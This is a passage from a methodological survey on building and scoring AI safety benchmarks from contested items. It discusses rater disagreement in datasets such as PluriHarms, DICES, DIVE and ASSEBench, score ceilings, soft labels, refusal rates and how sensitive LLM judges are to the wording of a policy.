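One hundred people in the US rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. Their average ratings rose with the predicted level (rank correlation 0.59), and the raters disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt they disagreed on asked which objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

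The correlation shows only that the level predicts average harm. The evidence on disagreement is weaker, because the target mix includes only about nine prompts at levels 0.0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0 combined. Because the scale has fixed ends, ratings also can't vary as much when their average is near one of them. The variance cannot exceed 475 if the average rating is 5, but it can reach 2,500 if the average is 50. The team did not have people rate a random sample of the 62,612 variants, so the results do not show how much the selection increased disagreement.

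Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variance in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. A feature that makes everyone rate a prompt as more harmful explains why ratings differ between prompts, but not why two people rate the same prompt differently. That disagreement comes from differences between raters, including how they react to particular content. A model with prompt features, rater traits and their interactions still explained only about 30% of the variance, so the measured traits leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

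The team also tested how well AI systems could predict each person's ratings on 50 of the prompts. Some systems first received ratings of the other 100 prompts, either averaged across people or from the person whose ratings they had to predict. The table shows the average error on the 100-point scale.

| System | No ratings given | Average ratings given | Person's own ratings given |
|---|---|---|---|
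| GPT-4.1 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1, with ratings summarised as a list of values | – | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| SafetyAnalyst, which weighs harms and benefits | – | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| WildGuard, probability of harm | 36.4 | – | – |
| WildGuard, safe-or-unsafe verdict | 40.3 | – | – |
| Random guesses | 38.6 | – | – |

WildGuard's verdicts did worse than random guesses, but the metric puts them at a disadvantage. It counts each verdict as 0 or 100, so either verdict is 50 points off when the rating is 50. WildGuard's probabilities did somewhat better.

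Giving GPT-4.1 a person's own ratings instead of averages cut its error by almost a quarter. GPT-5 did about as well, with an error of 19.5. Some of the gain may come from learning how strict a person is, which reveals little about their values. But when the team supplied only 10 or 20 of a person's ratings, ratings of similar prompts helped more than randomly chosen ones. With average ratings, choosing similar prompts made no consistent difference. This suggests that the model also picked up people's views on particular topics.

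### Existing votes and model errors

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) used rater disagreement to build DIVE, a set of 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge whose participants had submitted more than 6,000 images as unsafe. Each image already had six votes, one from the participant who submitted it and five from raters trained in safety policy. The team selected images with a 3–3 vote first. A new pool of 637 people then rated the selected images for harm, giving about 32 usable ratings per image.

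The participant always voted "unsafe", so a 3–3 vote meant that the trained raters had split 3–2 in favour of "safe". After the 3–3 images, the team took those with two "unsafe" votes, where the trained raters had split 4–1 in favour of "safe". Images with four "unsafe" votes came next, where the trained raters had split 3–2 in favour of "unsafe". The team deliberately favoured cases where a participant saw harm that most trained raters did not. This is a good way to find overlooked harms, but it does not select the images that divided the trained raters most.

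A model's mistakes can also be used to predict human disagreement, but only weakly. *Paved with True Intents* collected prompts that a guard model had misclassified, on the expectation that many would be borderline. But people found some of them easy to judge. In about 40% of the pairs of ratings on the same prompt, both raters chose "completely harmful" or both chose "completely safe". Kappa was 0.55, the same as for the prompts in WildGuardTest, although the raters and instructions differed.

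*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) adds a generated image to its "Hard" pool if three AI raters disagree with one another, or if they agree but contradict the model under test. Disagreement among the raters suggests that people might also disagree, whereas a unanimous vote against the model more likely means that the model is wrong. Builders who use both signals should record which one applied to each item, so that they can score the two groups separately.

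### Large rater pools

DICES is now a common source of contested cases, although its builders did not select conversations by measured or predicted disagreement. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) started with about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation had at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last response.

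DICES-990 contains conversations sampled from three levels of adversariality, and 173 people in India and the US supplied 60 to 70 ratings for each conversation. DICES-350 contains equal numbers of conversations that earlier raters had labelled safe and unsafe, and 123 people in the US rated all 350. Balancing safe and unsafe labels does not balance clear and contested items, since raters could be unanimous on every conversation in such a sample. In-house experts considered more than 40% of the DICES-350 conversations benign and about 20% debatable.

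The large pools make up for this by allowing disagreement to be measured precisely after selection. The team removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. If the wider pool is evenly divided on a conversation, 104 ratings estimate its share of "unsafe" votes with a 95% margin of about ±10 percentage points, compared with about ±44 for five ratings. The margin is still about ±21 points for a group such as the 22 Latine raters, so comparisons between groups on a single conversation are imprecise. Having so many ratings also allows the resampling studies described earlier.

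However many votes they collect, benchmark builders still have to decide whose judgment should count. In DICES-350, the expert label contradicted the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts write rating guidelines for a living, so they may have applied a policy that the crowd did not know.

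Aroyo and colleagues caution that more work is needed to separate sincerely held beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. They removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Timing is good evidence of haste, but a rater who labels all 350 conversations safe may be careless or lenient. Demographic traits offer little help in telling which. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement in DICES (an alpha of 0.24) and only a weak link between ratings and demographic traits.

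The way DICES-350 combined each rater's answers could also turn occasional mistakes into disagreement. It had 16 detailed safety questions, and a single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". A rater with a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question would call about 28% of entirely safe conversations unsafe, if the errors were independent. Adding raters would make the estimate of the resulting split more precise but would not remove the split.

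### Strict and lenient labels

Luo, Dai and colleagues (*AgentAuditor*, 2025) built ASSEBench to test how well language models judge the actions of AI agents. They ran three models as agents on existing benchmarks and had five experts label the resulting records. ASSEBench has 1,476 records on safety and 817 on security, here meaning deliberate attacks.

The experts also flagged ambiguous records, including those where the harm was minor or speculative, those where people with different tolerance for risk might disagree, and those that did not show what the agent's action led to. The flag is a form of predicted disagreement, since it is based on an expert's opinion that a case is unclear, rather than a count of votes. It covers both contested records and records that lack information. Separate flags would let a builder repair or remove the incomplete records and keep the contested ones.

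The team then relabelled the ambiguous safety records under two standards. Under the strict standard, a record is unsafe if any plausible interpretation could lead to harm. Under the lenient standard, a record is safe unless it contains clear and direct evidence of significant harm, malicious intent or a broken safety rule. In one example, a user wants to get around a filter that blocks pirated films, and the agent refuses to provide links but explains how VPNs and the Tor browser work. This record is unsafe under the strict standard and safe under the lenient one.

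Two labels of this kind give different information from a split vote. The same five raters could all agree that the VPN answer is unsafe under the strict standard and safe under the lenient one. The labels show that the verdict depends on the standard, but not how many people would choose each standard. A nearly even vote in DICES shows how many raters took each side, though they might have agreed if the rule had been clearer.

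Moving from the strict standard to the lenient one lowers the benchmark's published count of unsafe records from 835 to 575. The difference of 260 is 18% of the safety records and 11% of all 2,293 records, in line with the rough figure of 10% that Weng and colleagues gave for the benchmark. The original labels include 806 unsafe records, so the experts' ordinary judgment was already close to the strict standard.

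The 260 records are spread unevenly across the agents' tasks:

| Task | Records | Unsafe, strict | Unsafe, lenient | Labels that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device and environment control | 113 | 89 | 37 | 46% |
| Task automation | 115 | 93 | 54 | 34% |
| Information retrieval and analysis | 139 | 68 | 29 | 28% |
| Email management | 81 | 61 | 58 | 4% |
| Web browsing | 96 | 62 | 60 | 2% |
| Financial operations | 71 | 47 | 46 | 1% |

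Device control, task automation and information retrieval account for a quarter of the safety records but half of those whose label changes with the standard. A developer of a home-automation agent would need to choose a standard before using the benchmark, but the choice would hardly matter for a financial agent.

The standard can also change which judge looks better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on the strict labels (83.5% vs. 68.0%) but less accurate on the lenient ones (74.1% vs. 82.6%). Claude caught nearly all unsafe records but raised many false alarms, while Gemini missed about half of the unsafe records. Claude had the higher F1 under both standards.

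The published scores imply that Claude flagged 73% of records in the strict run and 64% in the lenient run, while Gemini flagged 30% and 22%, so something besides the labels changed between the runs. The reversal in accuracy probably does not depend on this change, because Claude's verdicts from the strict run would have matched only about 66% of the lenient labels.

A judge can learn from examples which standard applies. Luo and colleagues had each model retrieve the most relevant examples for each new case from a memory of labelled records with written explanations. Gemini's accuracy rose to 91.3% on the strict labels and 91.4% on the lenient ones. A judge that gave the same verdicts under both standards could average only about 91%, even if it made no mistakes on the records labelled the same under both, so Gemini almost certainly adjusted its verdicts to the standard. Examples cannot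 resolve a split vote this way if the raters understand the rule and still disagree.

### Threshold, natural share and topic balance

A builder who selects contested items by vote needs a threshold that suits the number of raters. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four ratings, because a lone dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong button. It cites an estimate that two random mistakes may be 100 times less likely than one. That estimate holds only if each rater makes a mistake about 1% of the time or less. At a 10% rate, one mistake among four raters is only six times as likely as two. A minimum of four ratings still allows 3–1 votes, so a builder worried about single mistakes should require at least two dissenters.

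DIVE had no fixed threshold for disagreement. Rastogi and colleagues sorted the images by topic and type of harm, aiming for 50 in most combinations, and took the most divided images first. They could fill some combinations with near-even splits, but in those with few divided images they also had to accept images on which nearly everyone had agreed. This gives good coverage of topics, but "contested" means different levels of disagreement in different topics. A builder who wants both balance and a fixed threshold may have to collect more material for some topics or accept smaller groups.

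None of these datasets shows how common contested cases are in ordinary use. The prompts in *PluriHarms* are synthetic, and the material in DICES and DIVE comes from people trying to make a system fail. Luo and colleagues gave priority to ambiguous safety records when they cut their collection down to the final benchmark, and they rewrote some safe records to make them unsafe. Even figures from less selective material depend on how disagreement is measured. The conflict rates that Oesterling and colleagues found in BeaverTails, for example, reflect disagreement between models, not among people.

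The random sample needed to estimate the natural share of contested cases can also serve as a comparison group, if the same kind of raters judge it under the same instructions as the selected items. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tests models on both random and high-variance subsets, and *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* keeps a "Regular" pool sampled without regard to disagreement. If a model does badly only on the selected items, the difficulty of the source as a whole doesn't fully explain the result.

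### A balanced subset and its weights

Oversampling means taking more items of one kind than their natural share. It is useful for contested items, which are often scarce, and for less common topics within the contested subset. Suppose a source contains 1,000 contested items, of which 800 are about self-harm and 200 about politics. A random sample of 200 would include about 40 political items. If a model got 40% of those right, the 95% margin of error would be about ±15 percentage points. Taking 100 items from each topic instead would reduce the margin to about ±10.

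The objection is that a balanced subset no longer represents what the system encounters. If the model gets 70% of the self-harm items and 40% of the political ones right, it scores 55% on the balanced subset but would score 64% on all 1,000 contested items. The 55% would therefore underestimate performance on the source by nine points, even with perfect labels.

Known sampling rates answer this objection. The builder took one in eight self-harm items and one in two political items, so each self-harm result counts for eight items and each political result for two:

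(100 × 0.70 × 8 + 100 × 0.40 × 2) / 1,000 = 64%

The same reweighting can restore the clear items to their natural share. It works even if some "contested" items are really clear ones on which raters split by chance, because the sampling rate applies to the whole group the builder drew them from. Builders can therefore report the balanced scores for diagnosis and the reweighted score as an estimate of the score on the source data.

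Strong oversampling makes the reweighted score less precise. The 62,612 variants behind *PluriHarms* are spread evenly over eleven levels, so each level makes up about 9% of the variants. The target mix has only one or two prompts at level 0.0 to represent that 9%. Weighting the levels back to equal shares would make the score from the 150 prompts about as precise as one from 49 equally weighted prompts. A builder who plans to reweight should include more items from the groups that the benchmark would otherwise undersample, even if those items are less interesting.

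Reweighting also requires random selection within each group and some chance of selection for every item. The genetic algorithm chose prompts by how well they fitted a target, and the DIVE team chose images by rank, so neither method gives each item a known chance of selection. Stratified random sampling, which was used for DICES-990, is better suited to reweighting.

Even then, the weighted results describe only the source from which the items were drawn. Reweighted results from DICES could describe the full collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot, but not everyday conversations. To estimate performance in actual use, a builder has to sample from that use or find out how often each kind of item occurs in it.

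### Releasing individual ratings

As with HateCheck, publishing every rating lets other researchers change the threshold. Aroyo and colleagues released each rater's answers with an anonymous identifier, demographic details and, for DICES-350, the time taken. They included the raters they had removed from their own analysis, so others can restore them. Others can also test whether a few strict raters caused a split. The final labels and ambiguity flags in ASSEBench do not show how many of the five experts found a record unclear.

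An average rating can hide disagreement. A prompt that every rater scores 50 has the same average as one that half the raters score 0 and half score 100. Vote counts for each item would distinguish the two, but finding out whether the same people dissented every time requires rater identifiers.

Detailed data about raters also carries risks. *PluriHarms* warns that others could use its findings to profile or stereotype people. A combination of traits may also identify a rater in a small pool. Aroyo and colleagues told raters in the consent form that their de-identified ratings might become public, and let them decline any demographic question. Dataset builders have to get consent to publication before collecting the data, because they may not be able to reach raters later.

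First-round votes are worth publishing for AI raters too. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, AI raters that disagree read one another's reasons and reconsider, so an item they first disagreed on can end with a unanimous vote.

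## Experiments on scoring: what a result on contested items means

A guard model's score of 60% on contested items may be close to the best any system could reach, even though it looks little better than a coin toss. The gold labels on these items depend partly on which raters happened to vote, and this limits how high a score can go. To interpret the 60%, a reader needs to know that limit, called the ceiling, and what the benchmark counted as a right answer.

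### The ceiling

Imagine a system that knows exactly how the rater pool divides on each item. To match as many gold labels as possible, it gives the answer that most of the pool would give. If 60% of the pool would call an item unsafe, the system answers "unsafe", and it is right whenever at least three of five new raters vote the same way. The chance of that is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

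A perfectly informed system therefore matches the gold label on 68% of such items. If the rater pool divides evenly, the system matches the label on half of them, the same rate as flipping a coin.

| Share of the pool giving the more common answer | Match with one rater | Match with a majority of 5 | Match with a majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 69% |
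| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |

The one-rater column also gives the ceiling when a builder selects items because their five votes split 3–2 and then uses those same votes to label them. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the 3–2 group held about 65 clear items and 125 evenly divided ones. A perfectly informed system would match 64% of the original labels in that group, or 67% of labels from five new raters. Guessing would match 50%, so a perfectly informed system would score only 14 to 17 points above guessing, about twice the ±7-point margin of error on a single score.

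The ceiling also helps explain the steep falls in accuracy on divided tweets. If p, the share of the pool voting "offensive", were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ceiling would be 98% on tweets with a 5–0 vote, 89% on 4–1 tweets and 66% on 3–2 tweets. In Lu and colleagues' results, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 34 points between the 5–0 and 3–2 tweets, while this ceiling falls by 33. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to the labels' mistakes, it gave the pool's majority answer on about 95% of the 5–0 tweets and 82% of the 3–2 tweets, a much smaller fall than in the raw scores. These estimates are rough because the real spread of p is unknown.

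A system that always gives the rater pool's more common answer can outscore a human panel. When the pool divides 60–40, such a system matches the majority of a five-rater panel 68% of the time, while a second panel of five matches it only 57% of the time. A model that beats a human panel on contested items may simply give the more common answer more consistently than a small panel can.

### Four meanings of a right answer

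The 68% ceiling applies to agreement with a majority label. A score can also measure three other things, each with its own reference and metric.

| What the score measures | What the benchmark compares the answer with | Typical metric |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | The most common label | Accuracy or F1 |
| Closeness to the soft label | The distribution of votes | Manhattan distance or KL divergence |
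| Agreement with a named person or group | The ratings of that person or group | Accuracy or average error for each one |
| Compliance with a stated policy | The label that the policy requires | Accuracy under that policy |

Suppose 55 of 100 raters call an item unsafe and the other 45 call it safe. Four guard models each estimate the probability that the item is unsafe, and each outputs "unsafe" if its estimate is above one half.

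| Model's probability of "unsafe" | Verdict | Matches the majority | Manhattan distance | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | unsafe | yes | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 0.55 | unsafe | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | safe | no | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | safe | no | 1.08 | 2.67 |

The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences across labels. For the first model, this is |0.99 − 0.55| + |0.01 − 0.45| = 0.88. The KL divergence is Σh log₂(h/m), where h is the share of raters who chose a label and m is the model's probability for it. It becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to a label that many raters chose.

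The majority metric gives full credit to the model at 0.99 and none to the one at 0.45, while both soft-label metrics rank them in the opposite order. Which order is better depends on what the system is for. A service that sends doubtful posts to human moderators needs a model that recognises doubt, so closeness to the soft label matters. A service that must block or publish each post without human review needs a verdict. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that a model could predict the votes perfectly and still make decisions that many users reject. On this item, either decision would go against 45 or 55 of the 100 raters.

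### How divided items flatter a judge

Teams usually validate a judge by comparing its agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, showed that the result depends heavily on how many items in the test people disagree about. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The team ran the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet (an early-2024 model), 20 times on each item and took its most common answer. The agreement figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha.

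| Items | Share of items | Agreement between people | Agreement of judge with human majority | Judge gives the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five raters agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

On the whole set, the judge seems to agree with people slightly better than people agree with each other. By this measure, it seems far better than people on divided items and clearly worse on unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that divided items create an illusion of human-level judging and recommend reporting results separately by level of human agreement.

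A simulation in the same paper shows how the illusion arises. Two people label each item, and a random generator adds a third label. If the two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, their agreement is zero, but the random label always matches one of them. With enough items like this, the random labels appear to agree with people more than people agree with each other.

Some of the contrast in the table comes from how the comparison was set up, though. Agreement between people is 1.00 on the unanimous items because the team selected them for unanimity, so no judge could exceed it. On divided items, the human figure compares individual votes, while the judge's figure compares two majorities, which are steadier. The most useful number is therefore the judge's 11% error rate on unanimous items. In those cases the judge disagreed with all five people, so uncertain gold labels probably don't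 explain most of the errors.

The choice of human reference can also change which judge scores highest. Elangovan and colleagues compared three judges that rated the relevance of summaries, using the items on which fewer than 60% of the human ratings matched the median. Mistral Large had the highest rank correlation with the median of three experts (0.42, against 0.36 for Claude 3 Sonnet). When the reference was a single expert, Claude had the highest (0.22, against 0.19 for Mistral). These gaps between judges are small and may not hold in a new sample, but the drop in both judges' correlations from about 0.4 to 0.2 shows how much a score on divided items depends on the reference.

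Another way to test a reference is to remove some raters and see whether the scores change. *STABLEVAL* (2026) does this for a scoring method that takes disagreement into account, and compares it with majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model on four datasets. Majority labels are fragile under this test, since dropping one random vote from a 3–2 item leaves a 2–2 tie 60% of the time.

Preparing the data can remove disagreement before any method is applied. One of the four datasets, ConvAbuse, has a grade for messages that are ambiguous between abusive and harmless. *STABLEVAL* merges this grade with the harmless one, so a rater who found a message ambiguous no longer counts as disagreeing with one who found it harmless. A score also needs more than stability under this kind of test, since a method that gave every system the same score would be perfectly stable.

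### Soft labels need many votes

A soft label only estimates how the pool divides. If 55% of the pool would vote "unsafe", five raters can only produce shares of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. A system that predicts exactly 0.55 will miss the soft label by an average Manhattan distance of 0.36. With 100 raters, the average distance is about 0.08.

Selection adds a further error. When five raters happen to split 3–2 on an item that 90% of the pool agrees on, the item's soft label is 0.6, and a model that correctly predicts 0.9 is scored at a distance of 0.60 from it. Soft labels for a contested subset therefore need new votes, as majority labels do.

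Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested how well a recent model, gpt-5.6-terra, predicts how a large pool of people will divide in their labels, using 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, each labeled by 100 people. When Lail split each pair's 100 labels into two halves, the halves differed by an average Manhattan distance of 0.158. The model's predictions missed by about three times as much, although its stated confidence averaged over 90 out of 100. A prediction that matched the pool exactly would miss one half by only about 0.11, because only that half's chance error would count.

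The study also offers a way to decide which items should get more votes. The usual approach is to collect votes on the items where the model's predicted distribution is most even. But an even distribution can mean that the model lacks the information to predict how people would vote, or that people are in fact divided. More votes help only in the first case. Lail estimated the two kinds of uncertainty separately and sent the tenth of the items with the most uncertainty of the first kind for labelling. This removed 15.0 units of prediction error, compared with 8.2 for the usual approach. Choosing the items with the fewest existing votes removed 14.3, so a builder can get most of the benefit without a statistical model.

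When each item has only a few votes, a builder can pool votes across items. Elangovan and colleagues propose binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, which groups items by their median or most common human label. Within each group, it compares the distribution of all human ratings with that of all the judge's ratings. A score of 0 means the two distributions are identical.

This metric can hide errors on individual items, as the team acknowledges, and the problem is severe for contested subsets with two labels. Suppose 100 items each have a 3–2 vote for "unsafe", so 60% of all the human votes are "unsafe". A judge that labels 60 items "unsafe" at random and the rest "safe" gets a perfect divergence of 0. A judge that gives the majority label on all 100 items gets 0.24 and appears worse. The metric can reveal a general bias, such as a judge never using the top grade, but it cannot show whether a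 judge can tell one contested item from another.

### Raters who would accept either answer

Soft labels rest on the assumption that each vote shows what the rater believes. But some raters may think both answers are reasonable and pick one because the form requires it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, traces it to missing context and poorly defined concepts such as "stereotype".

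Forced-choice votes don't show which raters would accept either answer. Suppose 30 of the 100 raters would do so on the item with 55 "unsafe" and 45 "safe" votes. If all 30 voted "unsafe", then 55 raters accept "unsafe" and 75 accept "safe". If all 30 voted "safe", then 85 accept "unsafe" and 45 accept "safe". The votes are the same in both cases, but in the first, more raters accept the losing answer than the winning one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice votes cannot determine which case applies unless raters are told what to do when both answers seem reasonable.

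Their solution is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. The benchmark then calculates the average squared difference between the share of raters who accept each answer and the share of a judge's repeated runs that accept it. Whoever uses the judge can decide how to treat items on which both answers are acceptable. For example, a moderation service for children might block them, while a news archive might keep them.

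Guerdan and colleagues compared commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. In the published version, which covers nine models, the judge that agreed best with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse on the final task than the judge chosen with the new method. In the toxicity example, from a version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when the reference was the set of acceptable answers, and Claude's decisions to block or allow text were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral's.

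The datasets contained only forced-choice votes, so these rankings depend on a simulation of which other answers the human raters would have accepted. The team varied the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. It took the range of probabilities from the judges, whose acceptance it could measure directly. On the fluency of summaries, for example, the judges' probabilities ran from 0.10 to 0.53. The results show that forced choice can pick the wrong judge if people behave within the judges' range, but not how often it does in practice.

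A builder can find out by asking for both kinds of answer on a small sample of items. In the simulations, 100 items were enough to correct the forced-choice votes on the rest, and selecting judges with the corrected votes worked almost as well as using complete data. A builder can also add a "maybe" answer with a clear rule for using it, much like the boundary answers in *AcuityBench*. If only forced-choice votes are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the KL divergence with the human votes as the starting distribution, the version used in the table above. It worked nearly as well as their method until the assumed probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

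### Agreement with individuals and groups

The raters of the 55–45 item may also be divided by group. Suppose half of them belong to group A and half to group B, and 80% of group A and 30% of group B vote "unsafe". A model that answers "unsafe" then agrees with 80% of group A and 30% of group B. Reporting the two figures separately shows which group's view the model's verdicts match, which can't be seen from the majority label or the soft label.

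Gordon and colleagues developed a score of this kind for individuals. It measures how often a classifier's verdict matches each rater's own opinion instead of the majority's. Since a vote may be a slip, they first estimate the rater's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked many times. Let f be the chance that a vote differs from the rater's primary label. Someone who judges the same item twice gives two different answers with probability r = 2f(1 − f), so the benchmark builder can measure r by repeating items and calculate

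f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The team applied this correction to the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, which has 1.8 million comments and about 100,000 repeated ratings. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives an f of about 0.18. For a comment with six "toxic" votes and four "non-toxic" ones, the estimated split of primary labels is (0.6 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18), or about 65% to 35%. The comment looks less contested after the correction, but a large minority of the primary labels are still "non-toxic".

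The next step was to score an "oracle" that always gives the majority label. By the usual method, it would score 100% on every dataset. The table shows its accuracy against individual raters' labels.

| Task | Raw votes | Estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of news articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |
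| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |

On the toxicity task, the oracle's ROC AUC against individual raters was 0.73. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. The paper describes a correction "from .95 to .73", but these figures belong to different systems, because 0.95 is the best published model's score by the usual method. A real classifier that the team tested fell from 0.973 by the usual method to 0.726 against individual raters, almost the same as the oracle. By this measure, a classifier that matched the majority more often would gain little.

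No classifier could beat the oracle's accuracy, but one could beat it on some other metrics. Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's results as the highest any classifier could achieve, but the real classifier had slightly higher recall (0.499 against 0.494). A model could also get a higher ROC AUC than the oracle by ranking comments by the share of people who consider them toxic, because the oracle gives the same score to a comment with a 6–4 vote and one with a 10–0 vote.

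The correction only partly works. To test it, the team used 2,662 cases in which one person had rated the same comment at least three times, and treated that person's most common answer as the primary label. Correcting a single vote from each person brought the accuracy figure 27% closer to the one based on these repeated ratings. The team concedes that someone who changes their answer may be willing to accept either one. If so, marking a classifier wrong for choosing the less frequent answer is too harsh.

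In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained 15 algorithms to predict individual ratings in 46 datasets, several of them about hate speech and abuse. The algorithms made larger errors for more unusual raters, meaning those whose answers differed from a larger average share of the other raters on the same texts. The study did not find larger errors for people who had rated fewer texts.

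An average score can therefore look good while a system predicts dissenters' ratings badly. But this result does not show that the algorithms handle minority opinions worse than majority ones, because careless raters also disagree with others, and nobody can predict random clicks. Repeated ratings would help distinguish careless raters from consistent dissenters.

### Refusal rates and the choice of a standard

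A chat model's refusal rate on contested prompts shows how strict the model is. It measures accuracy only after someone decides which prompts the model should refuse.

Suppose model C refuses 70 of 100 contested prompts and model D refuses 30. A strict policy requires refusing 80 of the prompts, and a lenient one requires refusing 20. Under the strict policy, C's accuracy is between 50% and 90%, and D's is between 10% and 50%. Under the lenient policy, the two ranges are swapped. Which model is more accurate therefore depends on the policy, even though the refusal rates stay the same.

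Even under a chosen policy, C's refusal rate leaves its accuracy uncertain by 40 points because the rate does not show which prompts C refused. If all 70 refusals are among the 80 prompts that C should refuse under the strict policy, C is 90% accurate. If C refuses all 20 of the permitted prompts and only 50 of the others, it is 50% accurate. A builder needs a label for each prompt under the chosen policy to tell these cases apart.

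When no policy exists, refusal rates on clear prompts help to interpret the rate on contested ones. If C refuses 2% of clearly harmless prompts, 98% of clearly harmful ones and 70% of contested ones, it can tell the clear cases apart and leans towards caution on the contested ones. If it refuses 70% of all three kinds, its refusals have little to do with harm.

### Judges and the wording of a policy

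Scoring compliance with a policy avoids the question of whose opinion counts, but it requires a judge that applies what the policy says. The judge's verdicts should change when the policy's meaning changes but not when only its wording does, and Weng and colleagues tested for both.

Weng and colleagues made three kinds of rewrite that keep the policy's meaning. One changes sentence structure, one swaps words of equal force ("must not" becomes "is prohibited from"), and one moves exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. Three people checked each rewrite on six points, such as its scope, its exceptions and who bears the burden of proof, and the researchers used only rewrites that all three approved. They also ran each judge three times on the original policy to see how often its verdict changed without any rewording, and subtracted this baseline from the rate of change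 under the rewrites. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The last column of the table gives the share of changed verdicts that they call unreasonable, meaning that the record was clear and the rewrite kept the policy's meaning.

| Judge | Changes between identical runs | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changes, strict to lenient | Unreasonable share of changes |
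|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

Changes in sentence structure affected Gemini most, altering 10.4% of its verdicts beyond the baseline. For GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, moving the exceptions had the largest effect of the three rewrites, up to 9.1% for DeepSeek. In one case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The judge rated the record unsafe in every run with the original policy, but safe when the exceptions came first, although none of them applied. The second verdict seems right, so a rewording can make a judge more accurate and still show that its verdicts depend on wording.

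Gemini's 7.6% leaves out answers that the team could not read. Counting each of those as a change would raise the figure to 26.6%. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and committee notes, also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of the four smaller judges' verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

When the policy became more lenient, almost every changed verdict went from unsafe to safe, as it should. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges respond to a policy's meaning. The number of changes is less reassuring. In their main sample, half of the records have different human labels under the two standards. If the 200 records in this test had the same mix, a perfect judge would have changed about 100 verdicts. DeepSeek changed 141, so at least 41 of its changes would have been on records whose human label stays the same. Claude Haiku changed only 64, so it would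 have missed at least 36 of the records whose label should change.

GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge in the test, changed its verdicts no more often after equivalent rewrites than between identical runs. The paper still classes 31% of its changes as unreasonable and presents them as a remaining failure to follow the policy consistently. But that category includes ordinary variation between runs, which is enough to explain this judge's result, so the 31% figure can't show whether the wording caused the changes.

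The results also depend on the original policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to equivalent rewrites of the first policy and the most sensitive to those of a second policy. A builder should therefore test a judge on the policy the benchmark will use.

### From a balanced sample to the natural share

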